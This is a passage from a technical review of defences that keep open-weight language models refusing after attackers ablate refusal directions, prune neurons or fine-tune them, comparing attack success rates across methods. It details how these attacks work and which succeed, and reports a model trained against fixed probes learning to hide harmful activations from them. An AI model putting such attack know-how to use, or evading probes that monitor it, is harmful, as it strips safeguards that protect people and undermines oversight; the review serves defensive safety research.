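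That doesn't show that the remaining difference produces the refusals. In Llama-2, the distance shrank by 26% in the original model and 18% in the fine-tuned one. This gap is small compared with the difference in behaviour, since the original model then refused 21% of the questions and the fine-tuned one refused 93%.

Another explanation is the timing of the refusal. The candidate directions came from activations on the prompt. An ordinary refusal begins right after the prompt, but an extended refusal opens with a neutral overview and declines only several sentences later. Activations at the end of the prompt may therefore have more to do with how the answer opens, while the decision to decline forms later. A single direction could still control that decision without being among the candidates.

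The scoring may also have raised the measured refusal rate. The judge classified each reply as safe or unsafe, so a reply that gave the neutral overview without declining could count as a refusal. The fine-tuned models were also compared only with the original ones. Comparing them with a model fine-tuned on short refusals of the same requests would show how much of the gain comes from the longer wording.

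The experiment removed only one direction at a time. Demonstrating redundancy would require identifying a second feature and showing that it sustains refusal without the first. A refusal signal that is harder to find would explain the results at least as well. Hiding the signal can be a defence, and *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) openly proposes one, but it is useless against an attacker who has the original weights.

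### Training against disturbed activations

Latent adversarial training doesn't target the refusal direction explicitly. While the model processes a harmful request, an optimiser searches for a small change δ to its activations h that makes a safe answer as unlikely as possible. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the safe answer anyway:

minimise, over the weights, the largest value of loss(h + δ) for any δ no longer than ε

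Here ε limits the size of the disturbance. If refusal depends on one direction, the most damaging disturbance should point against it, so this training might force the model to spread refusal over several directions.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) tested this in Llama-2 7B. It compared the ordinary chat model with two other versions, one given latent adversarial training and one trained to withstand disturbances to the input vectors. It took the differences between activations for harmful and harmless requests and split them into perpendicular components, ordered by how much of the variation each explained.

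Latent adversarial training made the difference between harmful and harmless requests easier to capture with a single direction. The first component explained more than half of the variation after this training, compared with 44% and 49% in the other two models. Coalson and Hong, however, cite the study as evidence that refusal is distributed over several features. Their reading has some support, because two components mattered after the training, whereas the other models relied mainly on one. Together, those two components explained about 75% of the variation.

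The ablation results are consistent with this. The researchers removed each model's own refusal direction and then tested the model on 520 harmful requests. The model with latent adversarial training refused 17% of them, the ordinary model 20%, and the model trained against input disturbances 38%. The first two figures are too close to rank those models, but latent adversarial training clearly hadn't created a working backup for the removed direction. Latent adversarial training did help when the researchers removed the same direction from all three models. However, the direction computed from the latent-trained model was the most damaging, and anyone with that model's weights can compute it.

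### Training with the refusal direction removed

Searching for the worst disturbance takes a lot of compute. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) count 11 forward and backward passes through the model for every weight update in latent adversarial training. To see whether the refusal direction could replace the search, they compared it with 99 random vectors of the same length and found that refusal directions from the last few layers were close to the most damaging choice. This is a weak test, since random vectors barely overlap with any particular feature, but it justified trying the refusal direction.

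ReFAT trains a model to refuse harmful requests while removing the refusal direction from its activations in a random share of cases. It also trains the model to answer harmless requests helpfully, leaving the activations for those requests unmodified. Because training shifts the activations, ReFAT recomputes the direction every few steps. The method adds only about half a forward pass per update.

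Models trained with ReFAT were much harder to attack by removing the direction. Attack success fell from 53.3% to 10.4% in Llama-3 8B, from 85.6% to 21.1% in Mistral 7B, and from 92.8% to 18.8% in Gemma 7B. With ordinary refusal training on the same data, attack success was still 44–70%. ReFAT lowered compliance with harmless requests that look dangerous by at most four points.

Removing the direction still often made the ReFAT version of Llama open in a friendly, compliant tone, but the model then declined the request. Some adversarial suffixes still worked by pushing the model into another language or into slang. Yu and colleagues note that the harmless prompts they used to compute the refusal direction contained little of either, and they recommend more varied prompts.

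During training, DeepRefusal, the method of *Beyond Surface Alignment*, removes the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens. It also trains the model to refuse after a harmful answer has already begun. Unlike ReFAT, it computes the direction once, from the original model, and uses it throughout training. The success rate of attacks that remove the refusal direction fell from 92.5% to 0.2% in Llama-3 8B and from 78.9% to zero in Gemma 7B.

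The test result can depend on which direction is removed. After DeepRefusal training, removing the *original* Llama-2 7B's refusal direction produced no harmful answers, but removing a direction computed from the trained model succeeded on 36.9% of requests. The training had protected the model against removal of the direction used in training, but refusal still depended partly on another direction that the same standard method could find. In Llama-3 8B, by contrast, attacks using directions that the researchers built in three other ways succeeded at most 1.3% of the time.

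Unlike DeepRefusal, ReFAT recomputes the refusal direction during training. A version of DeepRefusal that did the same left Llama-3 8B with a 75.8% attack success rate under ablation. DeepRefusal reports that the recomputed directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal. But the success rate of attacks using harmful openings also rose, from 0.4% to 76.2%, even though the training still included such openings, so something else may have gone wrong in that run.

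Removing the direction more often during training also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Llama-3 8B refused 20% of harmless borderline requests when training never removed the direction and 49.5% when training removed it every time. The version the researchers recommend refused about 29%.

### The same defence can score very differently

Three studies removed the refusal direction from Llama-3 8B after different kinds of safety training. Their attack success rates, in percent, disagree sharply. Coalson and Hong tested both a difference in means and a direction that an optimiser had found:

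| Training | Yu and colleagues | *Beyond Surface Alignment* | Coalson and Hong, difference in means | Coalson and Hong, optimised direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 53.3 | 92.5 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| Refusing after a harmful opening | – | 77.7 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| Latent adversarial training | 45.0 | 91.0 | 51.5 | 23.5 |
| ReFAT | 10.4 | – | – | – |
| DeepRefusal | – | 0.2 | 16.0 | 37.5 |

The results vary partly because the papers define "removing" a direction differently. Yu and colleagues set the component along the refusal direction to its average on harmless prompts, while the others set it to zero. Ahmad and colleagues warn that zero can overshoot the harmless value, so Yu and colleagues' milder intervention may explain why even the original model answered only about half the requests.

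The gap between 77.7% and 2.0% for the same kind of training is harder to explain. The studies used different test requests, trained or obtained their models separately, and computed the directions from different prompts. Joad and colleagues found that the choice of prompts alone can decide whether an ablation works, so a low score from a single difference in means is weak evidence of robustness. For DeepRefusal, the optimised direction more than doubled the attack success rate.

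### Removing every direction found so far

ReFAT and DeepRefusal each remove one direction at a time, so the model can satisfy the training by moving refusal to another single direction. Coalson and Hong's fail-closed alignment is designed to close off this option. It repeats the following steps ten times:

1. Search the current model for a direction that stops refusal when removed and causes it when added. The search starts from a difference in means and improves it with the optimiser of Wollschläger and colleagues.
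2. Add the direction to the list of those found in earlier rounds.
3. Build an operation that removes all the directions on the list from the model's activations.
4. Fine-tune the model to refuse harmful requests while this operation is active, and to treat harmless requests as the original model did while it is switched off.

The researchers save the model after each round, test each version on a separate set of 50 harmful requests, and keep the one with the lowest attack success rate.

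The third step requires some care because the directions needn't be perpendicular. In the three-number example, take r₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and r₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8). Removing r₁ from the activation (3, 1, 2) leaves (1.44, −1.08, 2). Removing r₂ from this leaves about (1.44, −1.65, 1.24), whose component along r₁ is −0.46, so the second removal has partly undone the first. The method therefore replaces the list with perpendicular directions q₁, q₂ and so on that span the same dimensions, and removes those:

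x′ = x − (x·q₁)q₁ − (x·q₂)q₂ − …

In the example, this leaves a vector of length 2.46 along the only direction perpendicular to both r₁ and r₂. Any new refusal signal would have to lie along that direction, and removing it in a third round would leave nothing. A real model has thousands of dimensions, so ten removals would leave most of them available for a new signal.

The fourth step minimises an objective with two parts:

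−log P(refusal | harmful request, all listed directions removed) + λ × KL(original model ‖ new model)

The first part becomes small only if the model learns to refuse without using the listed directions. The second part applies to harmless requests and discourages the model from refusing everything, with λ setting its weight. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give every next token the same probability and grows as their predictions diverge. Gemma 2 2B complied with only 40.8% of harmless requests when trained without the second part, and with 94.5% when trained with the highest λ tested.

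The example answers, including the refusals, come from the original model. When the researchers used another model's answers instead, the jailbreak success rate nearly doubled. They suspect the model learned the other model's style rather than a new way to refuse.

### What happens when all ten directions are gone

In their central test, Coalson and Hong removed the learned directions from Llama-3 8B cumulatively, from one up to ten. The attack success rate rose from 0% to only 1%.

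For comparison, they trained another version in which each round removed only the latest direction, so the model could go back to using earlier ones. Like the first model, this one spread refusal over many directions. But as the researchers removed those directions, the attack success rate climbed steadily from 0% to 97%, whereas the first model could still refuse after its own were removed.

The 1% result is strong evidence that the model can refuse without those ten directions, but weaker evidence that the ten can substitute for one another, because something outside them must be producing the refusals when all ten are removed. Training had also already taught the model to refuse with the listed directions removed, so the test mainly shows that this ability carries over to new requests.

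The researchers added the directions one at a time to the activations for harmless requests. Five of the ten lowered the model's compliance below 80%, and three of those lowered it below 10%. At least three directions can therefore each trigger refusal almost alone when added at sufficient strength. A stricter test of redundancy would leave one direction intact, remove the others and whatever causes the 1% result, and check whether the remaining natural signal is enough to trigger refusal.

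The last five directions may hardly matter in normal use. On harmful requests, the activations had a cosine similarity of 0.07–0.08 with each of the first five directions and close to zero with each of the others. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds made the model encode refusal non-linearly, in a way that a search for directions cannot capture. If so, the method may have created a backup refusal mechanism that nobody can yet inspect. In a follow-up on the same model, eight of the ten directions were nonetheless more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones by a statistically significant margin, but that margin must be tiny for the later directions.

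### Jailbreaks and over-refusal

Protection against removal matters mainly for open-weight models. Coalson and Hong also tested whether redundant features help against attackers who can only send text. They ran six jailbreaks on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. In four of the models, they also removed newly computed refusal directions, one at a time. The table gives averages over the models, in percent:

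| Training | Jailbreak success | Harmless lookalikes refused | Success of removing one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 28.4 | 7.6 | 75.4 |
| Refusing after a harmful opening | 11.1 | 41.2 | 12.1 |
| Training against input disturbances | 4.5 | 53.6 | 5.4 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3 | 40.4 | 11.8 |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.1 | 38.8 | 22.4 |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.6 | 20.4 | 2.5 |

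Fail-closed alignment had the lowest average jailbreak success rate. It beat latent adversarial training by only 0.44 percentage points, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), but it clearly beat the other three methods. Latent adversarial training also did well against jailbreaks, even though it was the most vulnerable of the five methods to removing a direction, so a model can resist jailbreaks without resisting that kind of removal.

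The clearer advantage of fail-closed alignment is in over-refusal, where models refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones about half as often as they did after latent adversarial training. The effect of fail-closed alignment varied greatly between models. Llama-2 7B refused 54% of these requests after training, up from 28%, and Gemma 2 9B refused 24%, up from none. Qwen2.5-14B refused 4%, slightly less than before. Each figure is based on 50 requests.

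The result also held for a newer model, IBM's Granite 4.1 8B, released in 2026. Fail-closed alignment reduced the average jailbreak success rate from 46.0% to 1.9%, and the model refused none of the lookalikes. DeepRefusal reduced the rate further, to 0.7%, but the model refused 62% of the lookalikes.

Internal measurements partly support the idea that suppressing several features at once is hard for text attacks. In Llama-3 8B, an optimised suffix weakened each of the first five directions by 10–15%. Two other jailbreaks weakened the first two directions by 53–58% and the next three by 25–45%. No attack switched off all five, but each weakened all of them, so the directions don't fail independently under text attacks. They may get some of their information about the request from the same source.

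### Where fail-closed training breaks down

Removing the ten directions covered by training from a fail-closed version of Llama-3 8B gave a 1% attack success rate. Removing one newly optimised direction instead gave a 17% success rate, so a direction found after training can do more damage than all ten that the training covered. Two simpler defences did about as well against the new direction, with attack success rates of 16% for refusing after a harmful opening and 13.5% for training against input disturbances. The fail-closed versions of the other three models tested gave harmful answers to at most 1.5% of requests under either kind of removal.

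Llama-3 8B did much worse when the researchers supplied the start of a harmful answer for it to continue. The fail-closed version completed 83.5–87.5% of these answers, depending on the opening's length, while the Gemma and Qwen models completed at most 5.5%. One possible reason is that all ten of Llama's refusal features act mainly when an answer begins, so they offer no protection after that. Coalson and Hong say that some models may need training on such openings, which DeepRefusal already includes.

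The trained models also remained vulnerable to particular attacks. A jailbreak that reorders the words in a request succeeded on 21.5% of attempts against Gemma 2 9B, down from 82% before training. When the attack tried up to 7,200 random variations of each request, the success rate was 14% for Llama-2 7B and 12% for Gemma 2 2B, down from 98% and 82% in the original models. With DeepRefusal, the rate for Gemma 2 2B was 8%.

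Coalson and Hong did not test reasoning models, and they warn that these models may refuse through different mechanisms. In GPT-OSS-20B, ablating a single direction either had little effect or made the output incoherent, which suggests that the concern is real. A method that begins each round by finding a direction that controls refusal would have trouble with a model that has no such direction.

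### Removing neurons instead of directions

An attacker can also disable the neurons or weights that refusal depends on, without removing a direction. Fail-closed training does not include this attack, so the attack is a useful test of whether the redundancy from training extends beyond directions.

Coalson and Hong followed the procedure of Wei and colleagues, which spares components that matter for ordinary requests. They removed increasing numbers of the other components from four models, before and after fail-closed training, and measured the attack success rate and the average accuracy on six ordinary tests.

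Three of the four original models reached attack success rates of at least 85% while losing less than 8% of their accuracy. After fail-closed training, accuracy had to fall by about 19% before the success rate passed 85%. Llama-3 8B was the most robust of the original models, reaching 88% with a 13% loss of accuracy. After training, it reached only 78% with a loss of nearly 25%.

The attack therefore became harder but still possible. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the response contained no stock refusal phrases, so these figures may understate the protection. Coalson and Hong interpret the results as a sign of greater redundancy among neurons, but the results would look much the same if training had instead moved refusal into neurons that the model also needs for ordinary tasks. Either outcome helps a defender, because the attacker ends up with a less capable model.

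### What a stronger test would need

A defence can do well in a test only because the attacker doesn't know about it. An adaptive test lets an attacker who knows about the defence tailor the attack to the defended model. The tests so far are partly adaptive. Abu Shairah and colleagues recomputed their directions on the fine-tuned models, and the 36.9% figure for DeepRefusal also comes from a recomputed direction. In Coalson and Hong's comparison, three of the six jailbreaks searched for inputs that worked against each defended model, while the other three used fixed templates or rewrote the requests without reference to the model.

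Even the adaptive jailbreaks kept their usual goals. None was designed to suppress several refusal features together, which is the obvious way to attack a model known to have several. The removal tests also didn't use the defender's own method. An attacker with the weights can also search for a direction, remove it, and search again, but in the main comparison Coalson and Hong removed only one new direction from each finished model.

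Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, show that an attack's success can depend heavily on the effort put into it. They tried 96 versions of the weight edit on a Llama-3.1-8B model that other researchers' methods had made resistant to harmful fine-tuning. On one set of harmful requests, a version picked at random succeeded 4% of the time, while the version that did best on separate validation requests succeeded 84% of the time. For 96% of the requests, at least one of the 96 versions worked. That last figure overstates what any single edited model can do, but an attacker can keep several copies.

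Kuo and colleagues also propose a defence that simulates the weight edit during training. In their tests, it lowered the success of the edit, of supplied openings and of the two combined by only 10–20%. This is far less than the gains reported for ReFAT, DeepRefusal and fail-closed alignment, perhaps partly because Kuo and colleagues used a stronger attack. Nobody has yet tested those three methods against the same search.

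A convincing test would therefore repeatedly find and remove refusal directions from the finished model until it stops refusing or can no longer give useful answers. The number of rounds would measure how redundant refusal is, and the model's remaining ability would show whether the attacker has gained anything. The test would also have to include models trained for the same amount of time, but only to refuse after a harmful opening, because some of them also withstood the removal of a single direction.

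## What other defences are there, and where do they fail?

Redundancy training is meant to keep refusal working after an attacker has removed part of it. Other defences make the removal harder, make the result less useful to the attacker, hide the refusal signal, or restore refusal afterwards. A few do not depend on refusal.

### Making harmful fine-tuning costly

Ordinary safety training rewards refusal in the model as it stands. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) rewards refusal in the model as it would be after an attack. Kuo and colleagues describe how it works. Each round starts from the current weights θ, simulates a few steps of harmful fine-tuning, and measures how strongly the resulting model still prefers refusals to harmful answers. The training then changes θ to improve that result:

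minimise, over θ, the average of loss(attack(θ)) across the simulated attacks

A second term keeps the model's answers and activations on harmless text close to those of the original model. If the training works, the first steps of a real attack should make little progress.

A second method, SEAM, tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Let g₁ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g₂ the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. A step of harmful fine-tuning with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηg₁, which changes the loss on harmless answers by about

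−η(g₁·g₂)

SEAM trains the model so that the two gradients point in opposite directions, which makes g₁·g₂ negative. An attacker who fine-tunes the model to give harmful answers should then make it worse at everything else. For example, if both gradients have length 1, their cosine similarity is −0.8 and η is 0.1, each step raises the loss on harmless answers by 0.08. The product is symmetrical, so fine-tuning on harmless data should also make the model worse at giving harmful answers, at least for the first few steps.

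Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on harmful data, the attack that SEAM and TAR are meant to resist. The attack success rate was 76.6% without a defence, 73.4% with SEAM and 50.4% with TAR. The success rate doesn't measure how much ability the attacked model lost, so this is not a complete test of SEAM. But even before any attack, accuracy on MMLU fell from 68.0% to 63.0% with SEAM and to 47.4% with TAR. In tests in 2026, both kinds of model were also vulnerable to simple kinds of attack that their training had not simulated.

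Kuo and colleagues attribute the weakness to knowledge that remains in the weights. Fine-tuning often removes refusal rather than teaching anything new, so a defence against learning doesn't protect what the model already knows.

### Giving the attacker wrong answers

Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing refusal and tries to make the resulting model untrustworthy. The method trains the model to refuse normally, but to give fluent answers with a critical error once someone has removed the refusal direction. Its first stage minimises

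−log P(false answer | harmful request, direction removed) − log P(refusal | harmful request) + λ × KL(new model ‖ original model)

The first term resembles the one in fail-closed training, but its target is a false answer instead of a refusal. The third term keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original. A second stage samples answers from the attacked model and trains it to prefer the flawed ones to the usable ones.

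Russinovich tested whether a model can learn behaviour that appears only after an attack, using a harmless marker phrase in Qwen3-14B. One version learned to output the phrase while training simulated the removal of refusal, and the other learned it under normal conditions. The first version produced the phrase in 0.55% of its answers before a real attack and 99.98% afterwards. The second version's rate fell from 78.31% to 0.14%. The training conditions therefore determined when the behaviour appeared.

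The main experiment tested the defence on eight models from five families, using hazardous requests about chemistry and biology. An automated judge counted a flaw as fatal if the procedure would fail as written and a layperson wouldn't know why. In seven models, 51–90% of answers to new requests had a fatal flaw after an attack, 27–84 percentage points more than without the defence. The eighth, Qwen3.5-9B, reached only 20%, compared with 14% without the defence. Before any attack, the defended models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, and their scores on GSM8K fell by no more than two points.

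These gains are probably too high. A hazard expert who checked a sample confirmed 86% of the fatal flaws the judge had reported, but also found fatal flaws in about 40% of the answers the judge had passed. If those proportions hold for both defended and undefended models, the true difference between the models is 0.86 − 0.40 = 0.46 times the measured one, so a measured gain of 60 points becomes about 28. Russinovich likewise estimates that the true gains are roughly half the automated figures.

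A flawed answer also offers less protection when the attacker can repeat the request. Russinovich combined many answers to the same request and recovered a fully usable procedure for 2 of 24 requests with the defended Qwen3-14B and 15 of 24 with Qwen3.5-27B. An attacker with another source of hazardous information can also undo much of the defence.

Fine-tuning the attacked Qwen3-14B on harmless data lowered the share of fatally flawed answers from 83% to 42%. However, the share of critical details it stated correctly stayed at about 16%, because the answers became vaguer rather than more accurate. Without the defence, that share was 52%.

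### Who else receives the false answers?

The main objection to deliberate falsehoods is that they also reach people who mean no harm. Some users remove refusal because a model declines legitimate requests, and others download a modified model without knowing its history. An error can also make a dangerous procedure more dangerous. In one check, 6.9% of the defended models' answers were potentially more hazardous because of their errors, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models.

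The falsehoods can also spread beyond hazardous subjects. On ordinary questions about laboratory protocols, the defended version of GPT-OSS 20B gave a specific wrong value about five percentage points more often than the original, even with its refusal intact. After both versions were attacked, the defended one gave the correct value about ten points less often. The effect was smaller in most of the other models.

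Russinovich has not released any of the defended models, and argues that a release would need a warning that altered copies may state falsehoods confidently. The warning wouldn't defeat the defence, since it wouldn't identify which answers are false. But someone who uses an altered copy may not see a warning on the original model.

Harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken refusal, and it is unclear whether it could also bring out the false answers. Russinovich's tests with harmless data don't settle this, because they all began after an attacker had removed refusal.

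### Hiding the refusal signal

Truong tries to stop the attacker from finding the refusal direction in the first place. The method, called AMRA, rewrites the signal in a form that a difference in means is less likely to pick up. For a single direction r, it changes each selected matrix W that writes to the residual stream to

W′ = W + (a − r)(rᵀW)

where a is a short random vector, called an alias. Without a, this would be exactly the edit that removes refusal. With it, the matrix writes along a whatever it used to write along r.

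In the three-number example, r is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the output (3, 1, 2) has a component of 2.6 along it. If a is (0, 0, 0.1), the new output is (1.44, −1.08, 2.26). Its component along r is zero, and the signal now appears as an extra 0.26 in the third number. AMRA then adjusts the matrices that read from the residual stream so that they produce roughly the same results from the altered activations as they did from the original ones. The model should still refuse, but the difference between harmful and harmless requests is now much smaller and lies in a different direction.

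Truong recomputed the refusal direction on two protected models and removed it. The results are refusal scores, on which higher means more refusal, and not percentages:

| Model | Before removal, original | After removal, original | After removal, with AMRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 10.0 | 5.7 | 7.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.1 | −16.0 | −1.3 |

The Llama result is a poor test of protection, because the original model kept more than half of its score after the attack. Others have made the same model answer most harmful requests by removing a direction, so this attack was weak. The improvement in Gemma is large, but Truong acknowledges that the attack still partly succeeded. The defence also reduced Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.2% to 33.6%, whereas Llama's fell by only 1.4 points. Truong attributes the difference to the number of directions replaced, four in Gemma and one in Llama.

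Truong tested only one kind of attack and notes that a more sophisticated search might find the hidden signal. Results from a similar defence support this concern. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) adds a false signal for the attacker to find and remove, but Russinovich reports that attack success returned to 65% when the attacker re-estimated the direction.

Fool's Gold shares a basic limit with AMRA: it protects only models whose original weights have never been public.

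### Putting refusal back after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model for medicine or law may make it answer harmful requests that it previously refused. RefusalGuard is meant to prevent this during training. Two papers from November 2026 instead describe ways to repair the finished model without further training.

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, take the refusal direction r from the original model and use it to change selected weight matrices in the fine-tuned one:

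W′ = W + α r(rᵀΠW)

The matrix Π keeps only the part of the output that lies in the directions the layer uses most on harmful requests. If W used to output h, it now outputs

h + α(r·Πh)r

The repair therefore amplifies whatever refusal signal remains in that part of the output. For example, if Π keeps the first two numbers and α is 0.5, the output (3, 1, 2), which has r·Πh = 2.6, gains 1.3 in its refusal component. The output for a harmless request with r·Πh = 0.2 gains only 0.1.

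The edit that removes refusal has the same form, with α = −1 and Π filtering nothing out. The repair adds nothing if an attacker has already removed r from everything the matrix writes, because r·Πh is then zero for every input.

Ordinary fine-tuning usually leaves some of the refusal signal in place, so it can be amplified. In a medical version of Llama-2 7B, the layer that Chhabra and colleagues examined wrote about a quarter less along the refusal direction than in the original model. Almost all of this loss came from a weaker signal from earlier layers, not from changes to the layer's own weights, and the repair compensates for that weaker signal.

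The original model's direction worked better than one recomputed from the fine-tuned model. In a preliminary test without Π, adding the original direction cut the success rate of an optimised suffix from 31% to 4%, while adding the recomputed one cut it only to 25%. Chhabra and colleagues found that the update along the original direction distinguished harmful from harmless requests much better than the update along the recomputed one at the last token of the prompt, where the answer begins.

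They then tested the full method on five publicly available fine-tuned models. The table shows attack success before and after the repair, in percent, and the change in refusals of 1,000 ordinary instructions, in percentage points:

| Model and field | Optimised suffix | Harmful requests in that field | Change in mistaken refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, medicine | 31 → 6 | 28.8 → 11.6 | +0.2 |
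| Llama-2 7B, law | 66 → 43 | 17.0 → 6.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama-2 7B, finance | 62 → 47 | 8.5 → 7.1 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, medicine | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, finance | 66 → 1 | 71.8 → 7.0 | +1.3 |

The repair worked much better in Gemma than in the law and finance versions of Llama. In the Llama finance model, the fall from 8.5% to 7.1% is two fewer harmful answers out of 142. The small change in mistaken refusals is encouraging, but it was measured on ordinary instructions, which are an easier test than harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The researchers also tuned the repair separately for each model, so an owner would have to tune it too.

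*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) avoids some of that work by extracting a direction once from an original model and packaging it as a small add-on for many of its fine-tuned versions. Operators can attach or remove the add-on without retraining. In tests on several small Llama models, fine-tuning had lowered the average safety score by 4.9 points, and the add-on raised it by about 8.5 points, to slightly above the original level.

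Losses varied widely around that average. Excluding the one model of the eight that had never received instruction training, the average loss was about 3.1 points. Another model was 6.2 points safer than the original. Among the Qwen models, fine-tuning had not lowered safety on average but had increased over-refusal, and the add-on's trade-off between safety and usefulness was sharper. An owner should therefore measure what a model has lost before repairing it.

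Both methods help an owner who wants a safe model, but they offer little protection against an attacker who holds the weights and can detach the add-on, reverse the edit or remove the direction again. Han and Takahashi say they do not claim that their method withstands such attackers.

### Steering only when needed

An owner can also strengthen refusal while the model runs. Holding a refusal feature at a high value for every token damaged ability badly in the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues. Conditional steering tries to avoid this by intervening only when the activation crosses a threshold t along some direction c:

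x′ = x + a·r if x·c > t, and x′ = x otherwise

In the three-number example, harmful requests average 6.4 along r and harmless ones 1.4. With c = r and t = 4, the average harmless request would pass unchanged. But a jailbreak that lowers a harmful request's reading to 1.9 would also switch off the defence. A separate harm direction may be a better trigger, because some jailbreaks suppress refusal but leave the harm signal largely intact.

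The comparisons so far are discouraging. One defence tested was CAST, a conditional steering method from 2025. Chhabra and colleagues found that it raised mistaken refusals of ordinary instructions by 56–66 percentage points in the five models above. In Truong's tests, CAST cut Llama-3 8B's accuracy on MMLU from 69.1% to 33.3%. It barely reduced Gemma's MMLU accuracy, but offered little protection when an attacker removed the refusal direction.

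These results come from researchers who were testing CAST as a competitor to their own methods, and a better choice of threshold might have avoided some of the damage. Still, the results show that having a rule for when to steer does not guarantee few side effects. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also leave the steering out.

### Leaving hazardous knowledge out

If a model never learned how to do something dangerous, removing its refusal reveals much less. The strongest evidence for filtering dangerous material out of training data comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out documents related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about those threats, far more than earlier defences had withstood, and the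 researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering also doesn't help models that are already trained, as Russinovich points out. It suits only harms that depend on specialised knowledge. Writing harassment requires no rare facts, and a developer could hardly remove everything a model uses to write it without also removing much of the model's ability to write.

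### Checks outside the model

A provider that hosts a model can screen requests and answers with separate classifiers. These classifiers have their own weights, so suppressing refusal inside the main model does not disable them.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained classifiers on examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. In an automated test on a version of Claude, the classifiers reduced jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took 23.7% more computing power. In a later public challenge, four participants still got past all eight levels.

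*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reduced the computation this kind of screening needs. A simple probe reads the main model's activations in every conversation, and a stronger classifier examines only those the probe flags. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Using the model's activations saves computation, but it makes the probe depend on features that fine-tuning or steering could shift. A provider that offers those services would have to retest the probe after each change.

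Like other safeguards around a model, these classifiers help only while a provider hosts it.

### Protection against one attack may not extend to another

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) provides a striking example of this problem. The study began with a version of Llama 3 8B from which the researchers had removed refusal. They trained it using probes that classify each token's activation as harmful or harmless. If z is a probe's score, with positive values indicating harm, the penalty is

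max(0, 1 + z)

The penalty is zero when the score is −1 or below. With fixed probes, the model learned to shift all its activations to the harmless side while still giving harmful answers. Updating the probes after every step prevented this and made the answers much safer.

The table compares the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct with the version trained against 16 continuously updated probes. The scores run from 0 to 1, and higher means more harmful. The starting values vary slightly because the researchers scored each test separately:

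| Attack | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Probe-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusal directions | 0.09 → 0.76 | 0.13 → 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations | 0.11 → 0.12 | 0.09 → 0.83 |
| The same, with 20% harmful conversations | 0.11 → 0.86 | 0.09 → 0.66 |

The probe-trained model withstood the removal of refusal directions but lost nearly all its safety after fine-tuning on harmless data. Llama 3 8B Instruct showed the opposite pattern, so ranking the two models by their resistance to one attack would give the wrong order for the other.

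The first result is partly due to how the model avoids harm, which is almost never by refusing outright. Asked how to make a bomb, one probe-trained version gave a recipe for a "bomb dish", and other answers turned into garbled text. The removal tool searched for the change that produced the fewest refusals, but there were few refusals to reduce. The test doesn't show whether an attack aimed at the new behaviour would also fail.

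The researchers suggest that harmless fine-tuning was so damaging because the probe training had added only a small update to a model without refusal, and further training overrode that update. They did not test this explanation. Applying the same probe training to a model that still had its original refusal behaviour would help check it.

### Defences and routes of manipulation

The table below covers the defences and the main routes of attack. The figures come from different models, requests and judges, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Percentages are attack success rates unless the cell states otherwise. "Untested" means none of the results described so far covers that combination of defence and attack.

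| Defence | Text inputs | Activation steering | Removing directions or neurons | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed training | 28.4% → 1.6% on average | Untested | 75.4% → 2.5% for one direction; neuron removal harder but possible | Untested |
| RefusalGuard | Untested | Untested | Untested | 75.0% → 1.8% if the provider controls training |
| Tamper-resistant training (TAR, SEAM) | Untested | Untested | Weak | 76.6% → 50.4% with TAR, 73.4% with SEAM |
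| Deliberate falsehoods (Fool's Gold) | No protection, by design | Untested | Refusal lost, but 51–90% of answers fatally flawed in seven of eight models | Partly undone, depending on the data |
| Hidden refusal signal (AMRA) | Untested | Untested | Partial, against one attack | Untested |
| Adding refusal back | Suffix attacks: 31–66% → 0–47% | Untested | Untested; an attacker can reverse the repair | Repairs earlier damage; later fine-tuning untested |
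| Conditional steering (CAST) | Untested | Untested | Weak | Untested |
| Suppressing abnormal activations | Untested | One attack's success cut by 80% | Untested | Untested |
| Training against probes | Suffix attack: harm score 0.34 → 0.07 | Untested | Harm score 0.13 → 0.17 after removal | Harm score 0.09 → 0.83 after harmless training |
| Filtering training data | Fails if the prompt supplies the knowledge | Untested | Untested, but does not rely on refusal | Resisted 300 million tokens of hazardous text |
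| External classifiers | 86% → 4.4% | Untested | None if the attacker runs the model | Untested on hosted models; none if the attacker runs the model |
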